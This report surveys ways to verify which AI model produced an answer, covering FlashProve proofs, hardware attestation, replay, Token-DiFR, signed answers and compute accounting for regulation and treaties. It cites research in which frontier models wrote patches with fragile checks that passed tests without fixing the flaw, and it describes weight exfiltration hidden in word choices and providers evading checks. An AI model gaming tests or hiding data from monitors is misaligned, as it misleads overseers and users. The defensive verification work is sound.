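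If a smaller model answered "Yes" and M would have given the same answer, a valid proof shows only that the committed weights produce that answer, not that the provider's servers used them when the firm asked. The firm may therefore have paid M's price for a cheaper model's answer.

A provider could remove the mismatch by serving the whole-number model, but making the floating-point version repeatable would only help the provider measure the mismatch. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute* reports that common serving programs normally give identical results for repeated runs under fixed conditions, but not necessarily across software versions. With repeatable results, a provider could measure how often its served model and its committed model disagree and tell customers what failure rate to expect. It would have to measure again after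 each software update.

The company Attestable, a FlashProve competitor, also converts its models' matrix products to whole numbers and calls this a temporary limitation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

Random sampling would create more disagreements between the served and committed versions than greedy decoding does. To pick a token at random, software can assign each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draw a number and choose the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the stretch for "Paris" runs from 0 to 0.900 in the served version and from 0 to 0.893 in the committed version, and "located" comes next in both. A draw of 0.896 would produce "Paris" in the served version and "located" in the committed one, whereas greedy decoding would choose "Paris" in both.

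The chance of such a draw is only 0.7%. But if the chance were the same at every token and the draws were independent, about 88% of 300-token replies would contain at least one mismatch. A proof system for sampled replies would need to tolerate some of these mismatches too.

Sampling would also let a provider choose among genuine answers. If M outputs "No" to the firm's question one time in ten, a provider that wants to send "No" has to run M ten times on average. Deriving the draws from a secret seed fixed in advance, as described earlier, would limit this, but a provider that could alter the prompt could add a space to get a new draw. One solution is for the provider to commit to the whole prompt and its seed before the customer supplies a random number that also goes into the draw.

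### Hidden instructions, documents, tools and filters

Kind, writing on a personal website, distinguishes four guarantees a customer might want: that the provider ran the requested model, used the right parameters, passed on the customer's input unchanged, and returned the model's output unchanged. Kind writes that Anthropic "has been known to silently modify the inputs to their models". Such a change would make a FlashProve check fail against the customer's own copy of the input. But many apps have legitimate reasons to add text to the input.

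The table is an inference from the statement that FlashProve proves, and not a list of features it offers.

| What shaped the answer | How a proof could cover it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added by the app | As text before the question | The app's owner may want to keep them secret |
| Retrieved documents | As text in the prompt | They may be confidential, and the proof doesn't show that they are genuine |
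| Results from a tool | As text in the prompt | The proof doesn't show that the tool returned them |
| Hidden reasoning | As text between the question and the answer | The provider may conceal it, and it may not fit in the window |
| A filter | With a separate proof about the filter | Details could help people evade it |
| Several cooperating models | With one proof for each model's step | The customer would have to see the text passed between them, or get a proof that it matches |

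Suppose the law firm uses M through an app that adds the instruction "Answer No unless the contract contains the word 'termination'." The contract says "either party may end this agreement", so M answers "No". The provider can make a valid proof, but the firm can check it only if the app reveals the instruction, in which case the firm will also see why the answer is wrong.

An app developer who wants to keep the app's instructions secret might ask for a proof system that hides part of the input. This is possible in principle, since a zkSNARK can hide text just as it hides weights. But if the developer could put anything in the hidden part, they could write "Reply only with the word No", and the proof would be almost worthless to the firm. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the instructions beforehand and let someone trustworthy read them. The firm would then know that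 the model received its question with the instructions that person had approved.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word of the answer depends on it. Providers often don't show this reasoning to customers. The blogger Goedecke accuses OpenAI of introducing an API in 2025 to help conceal it. If a proof hid the reasoning, it would also have to show that M had written every token of it. Otherwise the provider could insert reasoning that ended "so the answer must be No", and M would probably answer No.

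A valid proof does not show that data from a tool reached the model unaltered. When a traveller asks the booking assistant whether a fare is refundable, the assistant looks up the fare and passes the result to the model. If an intruder changed "refundable" to "non-refundable" on the way, the model would report the wrong rule. The proof would still pass, because it starts from the text that reached the model. The airline could prevent this by digitally signing its data so that the customer could check where the text came from.

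Filters are harder to reconcile with proofs, because some are meant to go unnoticed. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses one that Anthropic described in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable. Anthropic's terms of service barred customers from using the model for "frontier LLM development". According to the card, if a classifier detected such use, Fable's behaviour would silently get worse. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens at inference as seriously as their published descriptions of how a model should behave.

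Whether a proof would expose such a filter depends on how the filter works. If it switched to other weights, the provider could not prove any answer that Fable would not have given. If it added an instruction to be less helpful, the proof would fail when checked against the customer's own copy of the text. In both cases, a customer who asked for proofs could discover that something had changed. But if the model had been trained to do worse on these requests, the bad answers would come from the committed weights and every proof would pass.

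### Late, missing and partial proofs

A late proof can't undo a leak that a reply has already caused, as 孙 points out. Suppose an intruder adds a line to a coding assistant's reply that copies the user's passwords to another server. If the developer runs the code at once, the passwords are copied within seconds. Proving and checking one token of a single request takes at least 75 seconds, and with a batch of 24, the first customer can't finish checking for about four minutes. The developer would then know from the failed proof to change the passwords.

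A customer can wait for the proof before doing anything irreversible. The law firm can spare four minutes before it advises a client. But an AI agent that takes 200 steps in a row and waits 75 seconds for a proof after each would need more than four extra hours. It would be more practical to let the agent read and draft without waiting, and require a proof only before it sends money, deletes files or runs unfamiliar code.

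Valid proofs for some answers also provide little evidence about any particular unchecked answer. If 44 randomly chosen answers pass, the provider is probably not replacing a tenth of its answers, but the one about the termination clause could still have come from a different model. The firm should ask for a proof of that answer soon, because the provider can't make one after deleting the text of the exchange or the weights of a retired model. A contract should therefore specify how long the provider must keep both.

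FlashProve also can't prove M's answer about a text too long for one window. A 20-page contract of 10,000 words would take up about 13,600 tokens, or more than 13 windows. The provider could prove M's answer about each part separately, but not its answer about the whole contract. M might correctly report a right to terminate on page 4 when the window leaves out the amendment on page 19 that removes it. Attestable's limit of 16,000 tokens would be enough for this contract, but not for a long case file.

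孙 stresses that FlashProve needs the provider to cooperate, since only the provider has the weights and the full record of the exchange. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues caught have no reason to take part. But a refusal doesn't show that a provider is cheating, because honest ones may not want to pay for the extra chips. Even a provider that proves every answer it declares may be running other computations on the same hardware. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) therefore pairs such proofs with separate measures to account for undeclared computation.

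## Other ways to verify which model ran

Few providers would use 70 times the normal chip time on every answer, so methods that need less computation matter. A provider can run the model on hardware that reports which software it started, let a trusted party rerun the model, or use a lighter cryptographic check. A model's maker can also sign the model's answers. With these methods, the checker must either trust more people than with FlashProve or accept a weaker guarantee.

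### Hardware attestation

The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the hardware closes to everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. While the machine starts up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip keeps one running value and updates it at every stage:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

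Suppose a server loads its firmware, an operating system, the serving software and then M's weights. Changing any of the four, or their order, produces a different final value, and no program can set the value back without restarting the machine. The chip signs the final value with a key that its manufacturer has certified, and this signed report is called the attestation.

The law firm's software would check the report's signature and compare its measurement with a published value before sending the contract. The firm would not see the weights, but the measurement has to include them. If it covered only the serving software, the provider could load a smaller model into the same approved program without changing the report.

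Older security chips protected only the main processor, so they were little use for a model that runs on a GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection by encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU and by stopping the host machine from reading the GPU's memory. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that combine this mode with similar protection from Intel. The customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the protected machine, and public logs keep the attestations so that an auditor can check what ran on a given day. Several small providers sell such services, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one.

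Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design of this kind on 18 June 2025. According to noze, a security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate key server releases its keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research". Google's Private AI Compute, described in a technical brief that November, is a working service. It uses protected AMD processors to receive requests and Google's own AI chips to run the model. A machine gets its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values".

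In that arrangement, Google does the comparison. The comparison keeps altered machines from joining Google's service, which protects users against intruders and rogue employees. But a user who suspects Google itself of swapping models would need to see the reference values and know which weights they represent. Anthropic's design has the same limit if Anthropic runs the key server.

Attestation takes far less computation than a proof. The model runs once, at close to its usual speed, and most of the extra work is encryption. But the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever reviewed the software behind the published value, and the people who guard the machines. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware, and noze points out that Nvidia lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats that the H100's confidential mode does not cover. This is a problem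 when the suspect is the provider, because it keeps the machine in its own building.

Recent failures, however, came from software. Miller describes a provider that left a server in a developer mode, which bypassed the protection. At another provider, an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside the protected machine. The hardware worked correctly in the second case, since the machine had started the software it was supposed to start. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. These incidents put customers' data at risk. No models are known to have been swapped, though an attacker who can run code beside a model could presumably replace it too.

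Reviewing the software is difficult. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the code behind these smaller services, a 2025 review of a shared component. Four volunteer reviews of one service, including one by Miller, missed the same flaw.

### Exact replay

A checker that holds M's weights can run M again. The provider serves its customers as usual and keeps the text of each exchange and the settings that affected it. The checker later reruns some of these exchanges, each in a single prefill pass.

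Rounding differences can change a model's output even when the prompt and settings are the same. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different texts. An auditor who required an exact match would often accuse honest providers.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that these differences are seldom random. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software version and the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many requests the server handles at once. The reply a customer gets can therefore change when the server gets busier, even though every step follows fixed rules.

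Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this with unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU model, software, number format, way of splitting the model across chips, and number of requests in the batch. Results also matched between two A100s from different cloud companies. The number of requests in the batch affected the results, but the text of other customers' requests made no difference in any experiment. A provider would therefore need to record one extra number, the count of requests in the batch, for each pass through the model.

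The exception was software for running some quantized models, in which many processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Runs with that software diverged, and recording the settings could not have prevented this. Switching to a different routine for the same model fixed the problem.

The auditor doesn't need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor, imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and reproduced a full pass through a small Qwen model bit for bit. This took a lot of detailed work, and for one operation the program looks up the GPU's answers in a four-gigabyte table covering every possible input.

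The other approach is to make the serving software give the same result whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version from Thinking Machines Lab. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it built for its V4 models. Even a 20% loss is far smaller than FlashProve's overhead, although it would apply to all of a provider's traffic and not only to the answers that someone checks.

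Exact agreement is worth some effort because a cheat can exploit a tolerance. If an auditor accepts any of several nearly tied words, a compromised server can smuggle out data through its choices among them. Without a tolerance, the check is pass or fail, and the rounding becomes evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

Replay still fails if the provider can't or won't describe its setup exactly. In Cankaya's tests, a major update to Nvidia's math libraries changed a model's intermediate values by 1 to 5%. For closed models, the larger obstacle is that the checker needs the weights. The law firm would have to rely on an evaluator or regulator that M's maker trusts with the weights, and believe what that party reports.

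### Statistical comparison

When the checker can't reproduce the provider's rounding, it can still test whether the differences are the size that rounding would cause. *DiFR* introduces a method for this called Token-DiFR. Roy Rinberg, who later helped develop FlashProve, co-wrote the paper.

The method works even when the model picks tokens at random, because the software derives its random numbers from a seed. vLLM adds a random number to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling tokens according to their probabilities. If the provider shares the seed, the checker can add the same random numbers.

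Suppose M scores "Yes" at 2.00 and "No" at 1.50, and the seed adds 0.30 to "Yes" and 1.10 to "No". The totals are 2.30 and 2.60, so M answers "No". The checker's chip rounds a little differently and gets 2.32 and 2.59, which also gives "No". If the provider had sent "Yes", the checker would record a gap of 0.27, the amount by which "Yes" fell short. Rounding differences between chips change a token only when the totals are almost tied, so the gaps they cause are usually small. Using another model, or a lower-precision copy of M, causes larger gaps.

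A single token is weak evidence of which model ran. In the tests, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly, but a slightly altered model often matched on more than 95%. The checker therefore averages the gaps over many tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 0.04 for a 4-bit copy and rounded to 0.00 for honest 16-bit runs.

The paper reports its results as AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a cheating provider looks more suspicious than a batch from an honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

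| Tokens compared | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The attention memory holds intermediate values for the earlier tokens, and providers often shrink it to save space. Token-DiFR's detection score for the 4-bit copy reached 0.999 at 300 tokens, about a page of text. A checker that can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of cases needs closer to 1,000 tokens. Token-DiFR also catches 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, while the black-box tests described earlier could hardly detect them. On this model, the standard test mostly missed a small change in temperature, but a variant that looks for rare large gaps did better.

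With some extra work, a provider can send a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values with each reply. *DiFR* compresses thousands of these values into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. This fingerprint needs up to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, run the real one over the finished text, and send a genuine fingerprint. The provider would keep part of its savings because prefill, the step that processes existing text, handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does, by the paper's estimate.

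Token-DiFR requires no extra work from an honest provider beyond sharing the seed. The checker runs one prefill pass for each answer it examines, while a FlashProve proof takes roughly 72 times as much computation as that pass.

For an open model, a customer can already do this without the provider's help by asking for greedy decoding, which needs no seed. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for laying out conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. The audit found differences in setup but no proof of cheating.

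A dishonest provider could cheat this version undetected by running the real model only for greedy requests, which few ordinary customers make. The customer needs the seed and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens to check normal traffic. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

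The maker of a closed model has the weights, so it can still use the method to check its own servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in its replies, for example by letting the secret data decide between two plausible words. The paper proposes sending the traffic to an isolated server that recomputes replies and flags unlikely choices. On the same Qwen model, this cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

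The paper gives its false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction, a difference that would matter to a company with heavy traffic. A checking server of this kind would also detect an intruder swapping the model. It would not protect customers from the company itself, which controls both servers.

### Opening random parts of the computation

The trace-sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues, which uses a hash-tree commitment, needs neither special hardware nor a second full run. The provider opens the entries of the committed record that lie along a few randomly chosen paths from the answer back through the layers to the input. The verifier checks whether each opened value follows from the ones before it in the computation.

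The provider's extra work falls from minutes with earlier proof systems to milliseconds, but the proofs are moderately larger. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker or an outside party, but does have to accept the statistical assumption that a different model would leave inconsistencies in so much of the record that checking a few paths is likely to find one.

If a false record is inconsistent along 10% of its paths, checking twenty random paths would detect it 88% of the time. The remaining 12% chance of missing it is far higher than FlashProve's negligible chance of error. This is good enough for a customer who sends thousands of questions, because a provider that cheats regularly will soon be caught and can be made to pay a penalty. But the law firm has only one question that matters, and a 12% chance of missing a false answer to it is high.

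The researchers tested the assumption on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. They tried to build false records by searching for values that fitted the desired answer, by working backwards through the layers, and by swapping the final scores. None of these attacks escaped detection. The results are encouraging, but unlike FlashProve's soundness theorem, they cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

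Another likely drawback is the loss of secrecy. To check that a value follows from earlier ones, a verifier normally needs the weights that connect them, so repeated openings could reveal a closed model piece by piece unless the provider added a zero-knowledge layer.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for a customer who can hire two competing providers. If the two give different answers, a referee asks both for their values halfway through the computation. If those values match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining section until one step is left, then computes that step to see who was wrong. For a computation of a billion steps, this would take about 30 questions. At least one provider must be honest, and both must round in exactly the same way, or two honest providers would accuse each other of errors.

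### Hidden test tokens

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts with cryptographic methods that prevent a provider from reading the prompt. One method splits the prompt into random-looking shares for several servers, which compute the answer together without any of them seeing the text. Another lets a single server calculate directly on encrypted numbers.

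The user inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt and changes the attention rules so that the test tokens and the real ones can't affect each other. The provider runs the model on the combined prompt and returns the scores at every position. The user then compares the scores for the test tokens with an existing table of the scores the named model should give.

The researchers added up the differences between the returned scores and the expected ones. On machines running the correct model, rounding produced a total of at most 10.9. The smallest total from a changed model was 471, after a single step of further training, and an 8-bit copy of Llama gave at least 3,499. A threshold of 15 to 20 would separate the correct models from the changed ones without error in all these cases. No test of the finished text comes close to that accuracy.

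A provider that wanted to run the real model only on the test tokens would have to guess their positions, and there are 176,851 ways to insert three test tokens into a prompt of 100 tokens. The method is much weaker against a provider that tampers with only one position. The chance that this position holds a test token is 3 in 103, so the tampering would go undetected 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues point out that it would also save almost no computation. That removes the incentive for a provider that wants to cut costs, but not for one that wants to spoil a particular answer.

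The user must trust whoever made the table of expected scores. That party could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove once that the table is correct, and everyone could then reuse it. The method also assumes that the weights are public, so it doesn't suit closed models.

The three extra tokens add almost no overhead, but private inference itself adds a lot, so the check has low overhead only for someone who already uses private inference. The researchers found that a related version of the method was about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof for one pass of Llama-2-7B. They treated zkLLM as the leading proof system, but FlashProve is so much faster than zkLLM that this advantage may have disappeared.

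### Answers signed by the model's maker

The resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested could pass off one model as another because an answer carries no mark of its origin. A digital signature would add that mark. The model's maker would sign each answer with a private key, the reseller would pass the signature on, and the customer would check it with the maker's public key. A common type of signature takes a small fraction of a second to make or check and is 64 bytes long, while FlashProve's proof is about 290,000 times larger.

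The signature has to cover more than the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic already return some of their models' hidden reasoning in sealed blocks, which customers can't read but send back with their next request. According to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the companies' servers rejected every altered block but accepted old, unaltered ones, even from a different customer's account. OpenAI's servers also accepted one model's block in a request to another model. The seals are meant for the companies' own servers to check, so customers can't use them as signatures, but a signature that covered only the reply would have the same weakness.

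The maker should sign the model's name, the full request and the reply together. If it signed only the reply, a reseller could buy one genuine "Yes" and attach it to every contract it received. The customer can also put a new random number in each request, so that the reseller can't reuse an earlier answer to the same question. If the reseller adds its own instructions, it has to show them to the customer, or the signature won't match.

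With all of this in place, the law firm would know that M's maker had produced the answer and labelled it as M's, but not whether the label was true. The maker could run a smaller model, label its answer "M" and sign it, and the signature would still be valid. Someone who stole the key could do the same with any text.

Even so, a signature would have stopped the best-documented fraud, in which the reseller cheats without the maker's involvement. A signed answer is also better evidence than the logs companies can show an auditor now. According to noze, Amazon's model service has logging off by default, and when customers turn it on, the log records the request and the reply but doesn't establish which weights ran.

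Signatures would also make FlashProve more useful. If the firm receives "No" and the provider later can't prove that the model produced it, the provider can claim that it never sent "No". If the reply were signed, the provider couldn't credibly deny sending it and would have to explain why it signed it. Major model makers don't appear to offer customers signed replies, even though the cryptography is decades old and costs almost nothing to use.

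### Comparison with FlashProve

The overhead in the table is for the provider or checker, per answer checked unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Whom or what the checker trusts | Weights stay secret from the checker | Overhead | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the software's reviewers and the guards of the machine | Yes | Small, on all traffic | In commercial use |
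| Exact replay | Its own rerun, or a party that holds the weights | No | One prefill pass, plus up to about 20% on all traffic with some deterministic software | Research code |
| Token-DiFR | Its own rerun, or a party that holds the weights | No | One prefill pass | Open-source tool for vLLM |
| Trace sampling | A statistical assumption about how models differ | Probably not fully | Milliseconds | Research, tested on Llama-2-7B |
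| Hidden test tokens | The maker of the table of scores and the privacy method | No, they must be public | Three extra tokens, on top of costly private inference | Research code |
| Signed answers | The model's maker | Yes | Almost none | Old cryptography, little sign of use for replies |
| FlashProve | The hash function, the verifier program and the link between commitment and name | Yes | 72 to 94 times prefill | Unmaintained prototype |

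The FlashProve overhead in the table comes from Pogorelec. A method in commercial use, like the one in the first row, may still fail against a determined cheat. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell. But the ratings assume a cooperative provider and users with limited skills, and Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

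A customer of an open model should usually start with Token-DiFR. The weights are available, the check takes little more compute than running the text through the model once, and for greedy requests the host doesn't have to agree to it. Exact replay makes more sense for an inspector who expects the provider to exploit any tolerance in the check and who can demand its software versions and batch sizes.

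Hardware attestation is the practical choice for a hospital or bank that wants to keep its prompts private, because it both protects the data and identifies the software. Either one should check whether the attestation report covers the model's weights. Hidden test tokens would suit a customer who needs the same privacy but doesn't trust any chip maker, uses an open model, and can accept slow answers.

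Someone who buys a closed model through a reseller mainly needs to know that the reseller passed on the maker's answer, so a signature from the maker would be enough. Until makers offer one, the customer has to rely on black-box tests, which Anthropic calls unreliable. Trace sampling could work for a business that sends a provider thousands of questions and can impose a penalty when it catches a false answer.

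The law firm, by contrast, has one important answer from a closed model. It can't see the weights and doesn't want to have to trust the maker, a chip company or an evaluator. If M's maker agrees to run the prover, FlashProve gives the firm the strongest evidence of any method in the table for a contract of a page or two. This costs a few cents and takes a minute or more.

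## Uses in evaluation, regulation and international agreements

The law firm needs evidence about one answer, while an evaluator or regulator needs evidence about a whole service, and a government that signs an agreement on AI needs evidence about everything another country's chips are doing. A proof about one answer supports less of a claim as the claim gets broader. Anthropic suggests uses for provable inference at all three levels and writes that it "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

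### Confirming that the tested model is the one in service

An evaluator's report is useful to customers only if they get the model the evaluator tested. The evaluator can verify this by checking proofs from its tests and from later answers against the same commitment.

The later answers should come from ordinary customers, because a provider may recognise an evaluator's account and send only that account's requests to the tested model. Suppose 500 customers each save a month's answers and pick one at random. If another model produced 1% of all answers, and its answers fail the check, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 500 proofs fails. The customers would have to show the evaluator the exchanges they picked, or run the verifier themselves and report the results.

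FlashProve's 1,024-token window is too short for the tests that matter most. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, an evaluator lets it work as an agent, writing and running code for hours. Such a test can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. The evaluator could prove which model produced short excerpts, but not which model made decisions that depended on everything earlier in the task.

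### Confirming that a provider serves only approved models

A regulator might want to check that every answer from a provider comes from a model on an approved list, a use that Constantin also describes. The regulator could pick exchanges at random from the provider's records and ask for proofs that match the listed commitments.

A provider could serve an unapproved model to some customers and leave those exchanges out of the records it shows the regulator. To prevent this, the regulator could require the provider to publish the root of a hash tree over each day's exchanges. Customers could then check that their own exchanges are in the tree, and a missing one would be evidence of hidden traffic.

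This works for paying customers, who can notice a missing record, but not for a model that a company uses only internally, because only its own staff could notice. Internal use matters because a developer can use its strongest model for research long before releasing it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists a sample treaty rule that would require approval even for models used only internally.

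### US testing and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, pre-release testing is officially voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to go further and called for mandatory tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

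If developers supplied a commitment along with early access, officials could later check that the released model was the one they had tested. The Information reported that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so it is unknown whether it includes such a provision.

Proofs would be less help in enforcing a ban. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Valid proofs from Anthropic's other models would not have shown officials that nobody was using the two withdrawn models in the meantime.

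Proofs could help a provider meet its duties under the European Union's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and to document adversarial testing. A provider could include the model's commitment in that documentation. Officials could later ask for proofs that customers are getting the documented model, though the Act doesn't require a provider to supply them.

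Inference proofs can't show whether a model is above the Act's threshold, because they don't show how much computation went into training. The EU relies on developers to report this themselves, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A US order that the government revoked in 2025 also relied on self-reporting, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

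### Proof of unsuccessful effort

A company may also want to show that it looked for a problem and found none. 孙 reports Anthropic's example of this, a million-token search of a software patch.

One H100 could make the 977 proofs needed in about two and a half hours, for about $6 at the rental price used earlier, and the files would take up 18 gigabytes. Anyone thinking of installing the patch could check the proofs or rely on a security company to do so. Whoever checks them would also have to read the model's text, or have software read it, to see whether it mentions a flaw. Publishing that text could show an attacker which parts of the code the model examined only briefly.

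Even an honest search that finds no flaw is evidence of effort but little evidence of safety. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patches contain a flaw, and that a million-token search finds an existing flaw 20% of the time. The model catches 60 of the flawed patches and misses 240. The 700 sound patches also pass, so 240 of the 940 patches that pass are flawed. A clean search therefore lowers the chance that a patch is flawed only from 30% to about 26%.

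With a model that finds 90% of flaws, only 30 of the 730 patches in which it finds no flaw would be flawed, or 4%. The proofs would be equally valid for both models. To interpret them, the user needs a separate evaluation of how well the named model finds this kind of flaw.

The stronger model would also make it harder for a company to hide a known flaw by repeating the search until one missed it. A search with the weaker model would miss the flaw four times out of five, so the company would usually need only one, but with the stronger model it would need ten on average if the searches were independent.

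Research on AI-written patches is a reason to take missed flaws seriously. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a vulnerability, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The experiment tested how well models repair code rather than how well they search it, but a model that overlooks a line of attack while writing a patch may well overlook it again when reviewing one.

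A proof of unsuccessful effort covers only the search the model made. Machine-checked proofs about the code itself, like those from Anthropic's formal verification project, are stronger evidence because they cover every input their theorems allow.

Developers could use the same kind of proof in safety evaluations. For example, a developer could show that it had used ten million tokens trying to get its model to help with a cyberattack and had failed. A regulator would still need an expert to judge whether the developer had tried hard enough and chosen good methods.

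### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The most ambitious use concerns agreements to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He expected progress to still seem fast after a slowdown.

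Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
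- pacing the frontier

One way to slow development would be to let companies keep serving their existing models but restrict the training of stronger ones. The same chips can do both, so an inspector can't tell which they are doing by counting them. 孙 reports that Anthropic thinks proofs could help with this. A regulator could require a company to prove that it ran the inference it declared for a given period.

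Better verification could also mean that countries give up less by signing an agreement. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off. With working verification tools, countries could switch the data centres back on for permitted uses.

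The main objection is that the proofs show that some inference took place but can't rule out that the company was training another model at the same time. Anthropic concedes this, according to 孙.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, treats verification as two problems. Inspectors have to check the computing a country declares and confirm that it did no other large-scale computing. The paper splits each problem in two again. The right-hand column is an inference from what FlashProve can prove.

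| What inspectors must establish | What FlashProve could contribute |
|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | Evidence about the outputs, but not about training |
| Declared models have the required properties | Proofs of a committed model's answers to test questions |
| Declared work accounts for all use of known data centres | Evidence that part of the declared work is genuine |
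| There are no hidden data centres or large hidden groups of chips | Nothing |

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they keep accounts of nuclear material and visit sites to check them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the treaty as an agreement that is credible because countries can check compliance. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

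Chip time is the AI equivalent of nuclear material. Inspectors would count the chips, work out how much computing they can do, and subtract the amount the declared work requires.

### A worked example of compute accounting

Suppose a company declares that it used its 100,000 H100s only for inference during a 30-day month, and its records list 350 trillion tokens. Suppose each chip handles an average of 1,500 tokens a second, or about 3.9 billion a month.

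| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors counted | 100,000 |
| Chips needed for 350 trillion tokens | 90,000 |
| Unexplained | 10,000 |

The unexplained chips could be idle or training a model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. In 30 days, 10,000 chips could therefore perform about 10²⁵ operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which the same chips could perform in less than four months.

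Power meters would help to tell idle chips from busy ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 busy ones add as much as seven megawatts to the data centre's consumption. If the meters showed that all 100,000 chips had been busy, the company would have to explain what the remaining 10,000 were doing.

A company could try to account for chips used for other work by inventing inference records, and proofs could help inspectors detect this. Proving all 350 trillion tokens in a month would take about 1.2 million H100s at FlashProve's speed, twelve times as many chips as the company has. But inspectors could check a random sample instead. About 46,000 proofs would give them a 99% chance of catching the company if it had invented just 0.01% of its records, the equivalent of nine chips' work. One H100 could make those proofs in about five days.

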